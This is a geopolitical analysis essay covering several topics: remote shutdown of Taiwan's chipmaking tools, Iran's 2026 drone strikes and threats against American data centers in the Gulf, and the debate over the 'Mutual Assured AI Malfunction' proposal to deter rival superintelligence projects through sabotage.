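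The method also has weaknesses. It is not publicly known whether a shutdown would be permanent. If ASML could reverse it, China, where the company still sells older machines, could press it to do so. Chinese engineers could also take apart an intact EUV machine and study it. The reported switch applies only to EUV machines, so TSMC's older production lines might keep running until they ran short of parts.

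The command also has to reach Taiwan. McKinney notes that fifteen fiber-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and that Chinese vessels have cut the two linking the outlying island of Matsu to Taiwan, supposedly by accident. If China cut the main cables and jammed other signals before invading, the command might never arrive. He recommends networks such as Starlink, whose satellites can pass signals to each other. The OneWeb service that Taiwan was acquiring lacked links between satellites and was easier to jam.

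A machine that stopped unless it regularly received permission to continue would not need a last-minute command. But an earthquake that broke the cables could then shut down Taiwan's most important industry in peacetime. China might not get working fabs by cutting the cables, because, according to Liu, the fabs depend on real-time connections to foreign suppliers for software and fault diagnosis.

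### Why China might attack the fabs itself

If Beijing doubted that it could capture working fabs, it might still want to deprive the United States of them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have made this more tempting. When China could buy the best chips from Taiwan, it too would have lost them if production stopped. The controls have since cut off most of China's supply, while American AI companies still depend on Taiwan's chips. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might see an attack as a way to take Taiwan and slow their rival at the same time.

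Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict an attack. They expect politics to remain the main influence on China's Taiwan policy, and they note that China's economy is fragile and that its leaders may think predictions of human-level AI are exaggerated. There is no public evidence that Beijing has threatened the fabs to slow American AI. In its latest unclassified assessment, quoted by The Straits Times in April 2026, American intelligence judged that China does not currently plan to invade in 2027 and has no fixed timeline for unification.

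China still depends on Taiwan for chips that the export controls do not cover, including many in its phones and cars. The 2022 study estimated a larger loss for China, reflecting this dependence. But McKinney points out that each new export control reduces the shock of a complete cutoff to China, because Chinese companies have already had to find substitutes. The gap between the two countries' potential losses has probably narrowed since 2022, at least for advanced chips.

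Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* relays an argument that China would gain in relative terms from a war that put both Taiwanese and South Korean fabs out of action, because it would have a larger share of the world's remaining production. Total production would be much smaller, so this makes sense only if Beijing cares more about its position relative to the United States than about its own economy. American companies could also keep using the chips already in their data centers. An attack would therefore only slow their growth, and China would need enough chips of its own to catch up in the meantime.

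Taiwan's fabs need imported energy and materials, so a blockade could stop production without destroying them. Analysts quoted in Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning China could strangle Taiwan without firing shot* say Chinese exercises have simulated cutting off Taiwan's ports and energy supply. China could offer to lift a blockade in return for concessions, but it could not offer to restore fabs it had destroyed with missiles.

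The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China uses such pressure to buy TSMC. The company's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and a buyer with Chinese state credit offers to purchase 51 percent. The stake would cost about $153 billion instead of $357 billion. Washington would then have to decide whether to fire the first shot over a blockade. Even if the sale went through, TSMC would still need ASML and American companies to supply it.

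### Fabs in Arizona

TSMC opened an advanced fab in Arizona in late 2024 and has since expanded its plans. Goldstein (2026) writes in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the company is spending $250 billion on ten plants. Samsung is building in Texas, and Intel is expanding in Arizona. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that projects under way should increase American chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still account for only about 10 percent of global output.

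Chips made in the United States also still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, which connects them to other components and encloses them for use. Let w be the share of the chips American companies need that fabs outside Taiwan can make, and k the share that plants outside Taiwan can package. If Taiwan were cut off, the usable supply would be the smaller of the two:

min(w, k)

If, for illustration, w = 0.25 and k = 0.05, only 5 percent of the needed chips would be available, and building more fabs would not help until packaging capacity caught up. TSMC plans to package chips in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

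As American chipmaking capacity grows, attacking Taiwan would do less to slow American AI, so if Beijing were seriously considering an attack for that purpose, it would have a reason to act early. Moulton also worries that greater American self-sufficiency could encourage an attack, because China might conclude that the United States would no longer bother to defend the island. Goldstein fears the opposite, that TSMC's investment may come to look like "a large bribe" that draws the United States into a war, and he argues that protecting fabs is no reason to fight one.

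Taiwan has long insisted that TSMC keep its newest technology on the island before taking it abroad, and Haver Analytics reports that the company's leading research and pilot production remain there. This helps preserve Washington's interest in defending Taiwan, but it also makes the fabs more attractive targets for anyone who wants to slow American AI.

Taiwan would also lose less by carrying out a demolition threat if TSMC had plants abroad, because its evacuated engineers would have somewhere to work and its customers would have another source of chips. Beijing might therefore find the threat more believable. Beijing would also have more reason to fear an embargo, since many of the remaining advanced fabs would be in the United States or allied countries, which could refuse to sell to China.

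## Iran's threats against American data centers in the Gulf, 2026

Many of the advanced chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan end up in data centers, and American companies have been building some of the largest new ones in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) offered them land, cheap energy and large sums of money. Both countries are within easy reach of Iranian missiles and drones. Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025) quotes Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, who said putting America's biggest data centers there suggested some of the president's staff had not done their homework. The White House replied that Trump was fully committed to the deals.

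Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and against Gulf states with American bases, and within about a day its drones had hit data centers.

### The strikes on Amazon

On 1 March, the drones directly hit two facilities in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power and storage. Another drone landed close enough to a third AWS site, in Bahrain, to damage it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, a data center research body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies. Iran said it had targeted Amazon deliberately.

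Amazon at first reported only a local power problem in Bahrain. Late on 2 March it acknowledged the drone strikes and described structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. Banks, payment companies, ride-sharing and food delivery services had trouble, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

Iran appears to have given no public warning of the strikes, so they could not have deterred anyone beforehand, but they made its later threats more believable. The first came ten days later. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that on 11 March a news outlet tied to the Revolutionary Guards, the force that leads Iran's missile and drone campaigns, listed 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that Iran planned to strike. The sites belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle.

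On the same day, a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. The center held salary data for the Guards and the regular army, and the attack interrupted their pay. CSIS does not name the attacker. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, writes that the United States attacked one Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes. This was probably the Tehran center.

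Amazon's Bahrain operation had more trouble around 23 March, when Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a status report from a networking company that uses AWS, noted problems in a second part of it. Amazon attributed the new disruption to the war but did not describe the damage. In April, Amazon permanently lost a second part of the Bahrain operation, and the whole operation went offline. Goldman dates the attack to 30 April, but he may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the strike, since MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* cites an Amazon dashboard update from that day.

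The evidence for an attack on Oracle is much weaker. The Modern War Institute writes that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes, but gives no source. It adds that Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate targets.

### Power plants against data centers

After the war began, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. On 21 March Trump threatened to hit Iran's energy infrastructure unless Iran fully reopened the strait within 48 hours. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records that he then postponed the attack by five days and again by ten. His threat was a form of compellence, with a clear demand and a deadline.

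The threat grew as the deadline moved. Deccan Herald's *US-Iran conflict* reports that Trump warned on 30 March that he would destroy Iran's energy resources and other vital infrastructure, and on 6 April that he could decimate the country within four hours. On 7 April he wrote that a "whole civilization will die tonight". Anadolu's *How the US-Israel war with Iran unfolded over 108 days* (2026) reports that United Nations officials and legal experts condemned this statement as possible incitement to war crimes.

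Iran answered in April by naming a target of its own. Its armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, a computing campus outside Abu Dhabi, and included a map of the site. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Johnson, in *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble’s Pressure Point*, puts the first phase at one gigawatt and $30 billion, out of five gigawatts planned. (Goldman gives $500 billion, but that is the announced cost of the separate Stargate program in the United States.)

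Each government was now threatening something it could not capture. Iran was trying to protect its power plants by threatening a half-built campus in a third country, whose government had no say in whether Trump attacked them. Hours after Trump's last post, the United States and Iran agreed to a truce.

### One war and two agreements

Reports give different dates for the end of the fighting, partly because it stopped twice. The two-week truce took effect on 8 April, after 40 days of fighting, though some accounts say 7 April, probably because of the time difference with Washington. Talks in Pakistan failed a few days later, but Trump extended the truce indefinitely. The US Navy also blockaded Iran.

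The two governments reached a preliminary agreement on 15 June. Republic World's *How the 108-Days of US-Israel-Iran War Unfolded* (2026) says the presidents signed a 14-point memorandum on 17 June that called for reopening the strait, halting military operations and negotiating for 60 days. The 108 days run from the first attack to the preliminary agreement, though most of the direct fighting between the two countries had ended in April.

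The memorandum lasted about three weeks. Iran fired on tankers that it said had broken the terms, and American forces struck back, completing a second round of strikes by 9 July, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). Since then the United States has occasionally struck Iranian targets, calling the operations limited or defensive, and has maintained a blockade. Yeni Şafak's *Iran threatens US data centers in Middle East* mentions only the April ceasefire, so readers could think it still held in late November.

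The last reported attack on a data center came during the July fighting. After American strikes at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's Bahrain site again on 21 July. The reason given on Telegram was that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Goldman treats the attack as real and mentions satellite images of extensive damage, but the site had also been hit earlier in the year. Amazon declined to comment.

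| Date | Site | Evidence of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon facilities, UAE | Amazon confirmed direct hits |
| 1 March | One Amazon facility, Bahrain | Amazon confirmed damage from a nearby drone |
| About 23 March | Amazon, Bahrain | Amazon confirmed disruption, without details |
| April | Second Amazon zone, Bahrain | Amazon confirmed damage |
| About a month after the first strikes | Oracle, Dubai | Modern War Institute reports damage without evidence |
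| 21 July | Amazon, Bahrain | Iranian claim; Amazon has not confirmed it |

If the July claim is true, Iran attacked a site that had been out of service for about three months. Such an attack could delay repairs, as the bombing of Leuna did, but could not interrupt any customer's service.

### Why separate zones did not save Bahrain

Amazon groups its cloud data centers into regions by location and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and cooling, far enough from the other zones that a fire or flood should not damage two at once. The UAE and Bahrain regions had three zones each. Customers can keep copies of their data in several zones and switch to another when one fails.

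This protects customers well against accidents, which rarely strike two zones together. Let p be the chance that a given zone fails in a year, and suppose the failures are independent. The chance of losing at least two zones out of three is

3p² − 2p³

If three zones fail independently, each with a 1 percent chance per year, the chance of losing at least two in the same year is about 0.0003, or once in more than 3,000 years. Now suppose the only danger is a war, with a 2 percent chance each year, in which the enemy has a 50 percent chance of knocking out each zone. Each zone still has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. But a war would bring a 50 percent chance of losing at least two zones, so the yearly chance of that loss is also 1 percent, more than thirty times higher than when the zones fail independently. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a design that works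 against burst pipes can fail against an enemy who chooses targets.

In March, the damage in Bahrain was still within what Amazon's cloud region there was designed to withstand. Amazon moved traffic away from the damaged zone and told customers to use the region's other two zones. According to status messages reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, Amazon first expected repairs in the region to take many hours, then at least a day, and by the end of April several months.

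On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data and resources held only in the Bahrain region. The damage had spread over several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". In the UAE, customers permanently lost what they had kept only in one of the three zones, and work continues on the other two. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* reports that Amazon will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027 and has promised one on the UAE in the coming months.

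The number of damaged zones cannot fully explain why Bahrain fared worse, because the UAE had lost the use of two zones on the first day. The severity of the damage to each building must matter too. The links between zones may also matter, since Amazon said in March that some services in the undamaged UAE zone were having problems because they depended on the other two. The company has not explained why Bahrain's data could not be saved using the third zone.

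On 2 March, Amazon began urging customers to copy their data elsewhere, and most of those in Bahrain had moved before the second zone failed in April. Those who waited could not move afterwards. MongoDB, a database company, reported that its clients' systems in Bahrain could not be changed or transferred. Some customers may have stayed because of rules that require certain data to remain in the country, though Amazon has not said who lost what.

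Customers could move much of their computing out of the data centers, much as Iran probably moved its enriched uranium before the bombing of 2025, but the buildings and chips had to stay. A bank that moves its accounts system to Europe takes up computers that someone else could have rented. Finding that capacity is easy when the lost region is small, but it would be harder to do for the work of a one-gigawatt campus full of specialized AI chips.

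### A crisis worse than 1929

Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards and now secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, revived the threat in October. He told Iranian state television that more than $2 trillion of US-linked technology infrastructure in the region was at risk. ENTER.CO's *Irán amenaza con atacar los Data Centers de IA de EE. UU* quotes him as saying that Iran had not yet made these assets targets but would destroy many of them if war broke out. Days later he extended the threat to undersea cables and the oil infrastructure of up to seven countries.

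His claim that Iran had not yet targeted such assets was wrong, since Iran had struck Amazon and published a list. But the claim makes sense as an implied assurance that the data centers would be safe if the United States stayed out of a new war.

On 26 November the Iranian news agency Mehr released an AI-generated video of burning American company headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) says that CNN published an interview with Rezaei three days later, and most outlets reported it on the 30th. Rezaei said that if Trump resumed the war, Iran would strike the data centers that American companies were building in the region, but he named no particular site. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said. He claimed the strikes would begin an American economic crisis "even worse than the 1929 crisis" and that no family's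 investments would escape.

The Gulf's data centers are large but make up a small part of the world's computing. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* cites an estimate of 115 in the six Gulf monarchies, while Johnson gives 233 for the region. Modern War Institute puts the world total at more than ten thousand, so the Gulf has one or two percent of them by number.

Power is a better measure, since data centers vary so much in size. According to the same article, data centers worldwide are expected to need another 100 gigawatts by 2030, which would double today's computing power. That suggests a total of roughly 100 gigawatts now and 200 in 2030. The first phase of Stargate UAE would be about 1 percent of today's total. All 5 gigawatts planned there and Saudi Arabia's planned 3.8 gigawatts would together be about 4.4 percent of the 2030 total. One planned campus in Texas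 would draw 11 gigawatts, more than the UAE and Saudi plans combined.

*Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the United States will have about half the world's data center market by 2030. If half the market means about 100 gigawatts, the Gulf projects would equal less than 9 percent of American capacity, even if American companies could use every chip in them. The Gulf's share of AI compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI systems, could be somewhat higher, because many older data centers are of little use for AI.

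Thirty billion dollars is about a thousandth of annual American economic output, which fell by roughly a quarter in the four years after 1929. Rezaei's two trillion dollars is close to the sum that, according to Goldman, the Gulf states have pledged for AI investments with the United States, but most of that investment does not yet exist as facilities that a missile could hit.

Rezaei could be relying on panic instead. AI spending has driven much of the recent growth in American share prices, and investors might sell if they decided the whole boom was unsafe. Johnson, who is very critical of Washington's policy, takes this possibility seriously. But the panic would have to spread from the Gulf to projects in Texas and Virginia, which Iranian drones cannot reach. The analysts CNN interviewed expected serious damage to Gulf economies and little to the American one. A wider war could do more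 harm, mostly through oil.

### What Washington did

American behavior gives little sign that threats against data centers worked. Two days after Iran published its list of 29 sites, American aircraft bombed military targets on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Trump issued his ultimatum eight days later. After the July strike in Bahrain, the United States imposed new sanctions and continued its blockade and occasional attacks.

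The effect of Iran's threats is hardest to judge in April, when Iran threatened Stargate in a video and Trump agreed to a truce instead of attacking the power plants. But Iran agreed at the same time to reopen the strait, as Trump had demanded. He had also postponed the attack twice in March, before the video came out and around the time his government sent Tehran a 15-point peace plan.

The case that Trump's own threat worked is somewhat stronger, since Iran gave way on the strait within hours of his deadline. But Iran had also endured 40 days of bombing and had its own reasons to want a pause. The result didn't last. The June memorandum again had to call for reopening the strait, and by November Iran was demanding seven concessions before it would reopen it.

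Domestic politics is a simpler explanation than Rezaei's threat for why Trump had not returned to full-scale war as of early December. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* reports that Republicans had just lost seats in the midterm elections and that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war. Earlier in November, before Rezaei's interview, Trump had also called a return to war "highly unlikely" if talks made progress. He has since suggested that he may attack if there is no agreement by New Year, so Rezaei's threat could soon be properly tested.

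Rezaei's red line is also vague. American forces have attacked Iranian targets repeatedly since July, and they struck an unmanned Iranian boat laying mines on the Sunday that CNN published the interview. Evidently these attacks did not count as resuming the war, so Trump may reasonably wonder how large an attack would have to be to count.

### The Gulf governments as the audience

Destroying a data center in Abu Dhabi would mainly hurt people in Abu Dhabi. Suppose the loss of a campus would do 10 units of damage, 7 to the UAE and 3 to American companies and the American government. Washington decides whether to go to war, but its own interests require it to weigh only the 3 American units. Iran can make the other 7 matter to Washington by frightening the UAE into lobbying the American government or refusing to let American forces use its territory.

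There is some evidence that Iran meant its threats to put pressure on neighboring countries that host American bases. In his first public remarks, on 12 March, its new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, urged those countries to shut the bases. Data centers are well suited to this kind of pressure because the Gulf states want to sell computing to the world once oil income declines, and they need foreign companies to believe that the buildings are safe. EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán* relays the view of an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that attacks would mainly hurt the host countries' economies and their reputation as a safe place to invest.

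Rezaei, though, chose an American broadcaster, CNN, and talked about American families' savings. He may well have meant to reach Gulf officials too, since they also watch CNN. Stephen N R, writing in Dubai, adds that such attacks would damage Tehran's relations with its neighbors. A government that has been bombed may also want more American protection.

So far the host countries have not visibly changed course. Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to multi-gigawatt data centers, and Goldman describes the Gulf states as still rich and committed to AI. The threats have had more effect on the insurance market. An insurance broker said that some clients were reconsidering their projects and that some insurers would not accept certain risks.

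### Smaller sites and stronger promises

The UAE is reportedly redesigning Stargate as a network of smaller sites around the country, but this claim deserves some caution because it comes from Johnson's opinion newsletter, which gives no source for it. Dispersing the sites would be a sensible response. If the first gigawatt were split equally among five sites, a missile that destroyed one would remove 20 percent of the computing power.

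Dispersal protects compute less well than it protects uranium. Iran can keep the option of building a bomb if one uranium store survives, but a company loses some output with every site destroyed. More sites also need more air defenses, and the largest AI training runs use more than 100,000 chips working together, which is easier when the chips are in one place.

Burying data centers would protect them better, but nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which would have to be removed from underground. Philip Wray, an insurance executive, told CNN that data centers are essentially giant warehouses and that not much could be done to harden them against bombs. The remaining option is air defense, and to help fund it, Pottinger proposed in 2025 that American companies building in the region contribute $3 billion a year. He said that the United States had spent $6 billion over two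 years defending its interests in the Gulf region against Iran's allies, so the companies' contribution would roughly match that annual spending.

Emily Harding argues in the CSIS article that Washington should instead deter the attacks by declaring that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. Washington would not say which companies it meant, and it would answer the first test with decisive force. She also proposes that the government share more intelligence with the companies and act as a backup insurer.

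Such a declaration might help in peacetime, when an attacker has something to lose by starting a fight. It could have done little in March, because the United States was already bombing Iran and had killed its leader. The additional punishment for hitting Amazon would have been small, much as it was for Iraq when it burned Kuwait's wells under bombardment. Leaving the companies unnamed would also force Iran to guess which attacks would bring retaliation, and Washington might have to go to war over a facility it had given little thought, or be seen to back down.

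### When a data center is a lawful target

The usual definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but most governments regard the definition as binding on all countries.

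Under this rule, a data center can lose its civilian protection if armed forces use it. The attacker must still take precautions and must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A site that serves banks and hospitals along with an army may therefore be a lawful target, but only within these limits. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that data centers aren't labeled as holding military data, and one building can hold both military and civilian data.

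Some facts support Iran's case for treating American data centers as military targets. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion cloud contract with the Pentagon, and the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But a military contract does not make all of a company's buildings military objectives. Iran would have to show that the sites it struck in the UAE and Bahrain were contributing to military action. It has published no evidence of that, and the Pentagon has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Whether Iran could lawfully use force in those countries at all is a separate question that depends partly on how American forces had used bases there.

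The strike on the Bank Sepah data center raises the same problem with an Iranian target. The data center held soldiers' salary records, but ordinary customers also lost online banking. The United States takes a broader view than most governments of what counts as a military target, and accepts attacks on things that sustain an enemy's war effort economically. That view makes it easier to justify hitting a bank that pays soldiers, and perhaps some power plants. It would also make it easier for Iran to justify hitting companies that supply the Pentagon.

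Rezaei's threat is harder to defend on either reading, because he proposed to destroy buildings still under construction, and the advantage he promised was a crash in the American stock market.

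## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Iran's April 2026 threat against the Stargate campus had little to do with what the computers there would be used for. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, had described how states might threaten one another's data centers because of the AI a rival could build in them. Its three American authors were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked.

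"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments would try to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, before it was completed. They would see the project as a threat to their survival, because a state that alone controlled such a system might develop weapons its rivals could not resist, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone.

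The paper describes a ladder of responses that begins with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. The next steps are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks on data centers are probably unnecessary, because spying and covert sabotage should be fairly easy.

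In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give several reasons why AI projects are easier to damage than to defend. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that putting them underground would be difficult. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer needs to keep up with its competitors.

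*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as what will happen by default and as something governments should make safer. States would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also distinguish dangerous projects from those that only serve consumers, and accept transparency measures and inspections, partly carried out by AI. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article summarizing the proposal, urged the United States to state its position on rivals' destabilizing projects clearly.

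MAIM resembles the raids on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites more than it resembles nuclear retaliation, despite its name, because the attack comes before the rival has the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja also make the comparison with Iran. They hope the arrangement will last for some years, until states can replace it with one they can verify.

### Would an AI lead be decisive?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a decisive lead to come from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. A country that started one even slightly ahead of its rivals might improve its systems so quickly that the rivals could never catch up.

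In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap would be so large. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States and progress was fairly steady. China could also probably steal an American model by copying its weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. A defender of the paper replied in the comments that this theft would arguably be a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between rivals.

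The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would free a state from nuclear deterrence. His chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. A state with AGI still could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and its opponent could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI may lose a great deal but need not fear conquest.

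However, governments will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the same collection, notes that a state might attack a rival's project because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. A state might also fail to act on a real danger because its leaders find it far-fetched. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally.

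### What a rival could observe

To sabotage the right project in time, a government has to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the things easiest to watch, such as chips and data centers, are unreliable guides to progress. A better algorithm can produce a large advance without any new construction. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released in January 2025, needed far less computing than competing American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

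Projects can also be spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some at several sites. Chinese laboratories are probably harder for foreign spies to enter, although outsiders can learn something about their progress from the models that Chinese companies release openly. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might hide data centers underground or split a model's training among several facilities.

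Poor information can cause missed alarms, in which a government overlooks a new design and its rival gets superintelligence first, and false alarms, in which it sabotages something harmless. As an example of a false alarm, Arnold describes an American government that sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

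False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 2 percent of the large projects a government watches are about to produce a decisive lead, and its analysts flag 90 percent of these but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so about five alarms in six would be false.

A government might still act on every alarm. If it thought missing a real threat would be ten times as bad as sabotaging a harmless project, it would act whenever the chance of a real threat was above one in eleven, and here the chance is almost one in six. The more dangerous superintelligence looks, the weaker the evidence a government will accept before attacking. Arnold fears that each side, knowing this about the other, would be tempted to strike first.

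Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, since states would spy on each other anyway and might panic. That is true, but a declared policy of sabotage gives the target another reason to hide its work, which leaves the state watching it with worse information. Inspections are meant to solve this problem.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out a circularity in the paper's suggestion that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. If a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, the threat isn't credible enough to win the inspections. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, but that would be a much more dangerous form of blackmail.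 Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with espionage and develop into verification later. This is plausible while laboratories' security remains poor.

Inspectors would still have trouble telling military AI from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the two are often functionally identical, so effective inspection would expose both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognizably different, for instance through special hardware.

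Espionage is a problem for MAIM because an agent who can report on a laboratory's progress can usually steal its research too. The laboratory would need security that keeps out terrorists but not a foreign intelligence service. Delaney notes that someone who favors MAIM might therefore advise against the highest level of cybersecurity. A laboratory or its government seems very unlikely to agree to that.

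### Finding a red line in gradual progress

Hendrycks has suggested making fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs a red line. He expects that such an effort would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

Abecassis thinks this is the latest point at which anyone could act. If the recursion took days or weeks, as some expect, other states would have almost no time to respond. An earlier line is hard to draw because developers improve general abilities at once. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict how much better. They can also improve a finished model considerably with further training or better tools.

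A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works even when its limits are vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if words fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

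A red line need not be exact, but a cyberattack is not a very close comparison for automating research. A blackout is a distinct event that a government can respond to. Automating research is a long process of ordinary business decisions, most of which look much like the previous month's. Small acts of sabotage could help mark the limit, provided that the target recognizes them as sabotage and knows who is responsible.

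Abecassis prefers an earlier line that rivals could monitor more easily, such as a limit on advanced chipmaking or on how much computing power a state may concentrate in data centers. But such a limit would also stop many projects that threaten nobody, and he accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

### Laboratories' own measures of automated research

Since Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply in September 2025, American laboratories have published figures directly relevant to the proposed red line. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined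 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

From these figures, a foreign government could learn that automated research is growing quickly and that people remain involved, but not when to act, since nothing special happens at 26 percent. If the share rose by another 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass half in February 2027 and reach 100 percent a year later, although the last part may be much harder to automate. A government that acted at 26 percent would be attacking a process that people still controlled, but waiting for 100 percent might be too late.

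The two companies also measure different things, so a government could not combine their figures into one scale. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders cannot check the ratings without access to internal records. A company seeking investment may want to report a high number, but if a high number could provoke sabotage, the company would have reason to report a lower one or stop publishing. Beijing could use the figures to help decide where to send its spies, but they are poor evidence on which to base an attack.

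### Why would a nuclear power risk retaliation?

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that a rival could deter the sabotage. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide that nuclear war was a greater danger than American domination, especially if they were unsure that domination would follow.

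Hendrycks and Khoja use the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as an example of successful deterrence. This example is a problem for their argument, because if the threat prevents attacks on the power grid, it might also prevent a cyberattack on a major AI project. Sabotage would probably have to stay below the level of damage that brings retaliation, and such limited damage might not stop the project.

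They have two answers. The first is that a state building superintelligence alone would be making a bid for total power, which other states could fairly treat as an act of war. Sabotage would then be self-defense, and governments would come to accept it as the danger became clearer. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The second answer is that a state can escalate gradually, showing more resolve at each step.

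Training an AI model is currently normal business, unlike firing missiles at a data center, though norms may well change. Attacks on nuclear programs offer only limited guidance, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

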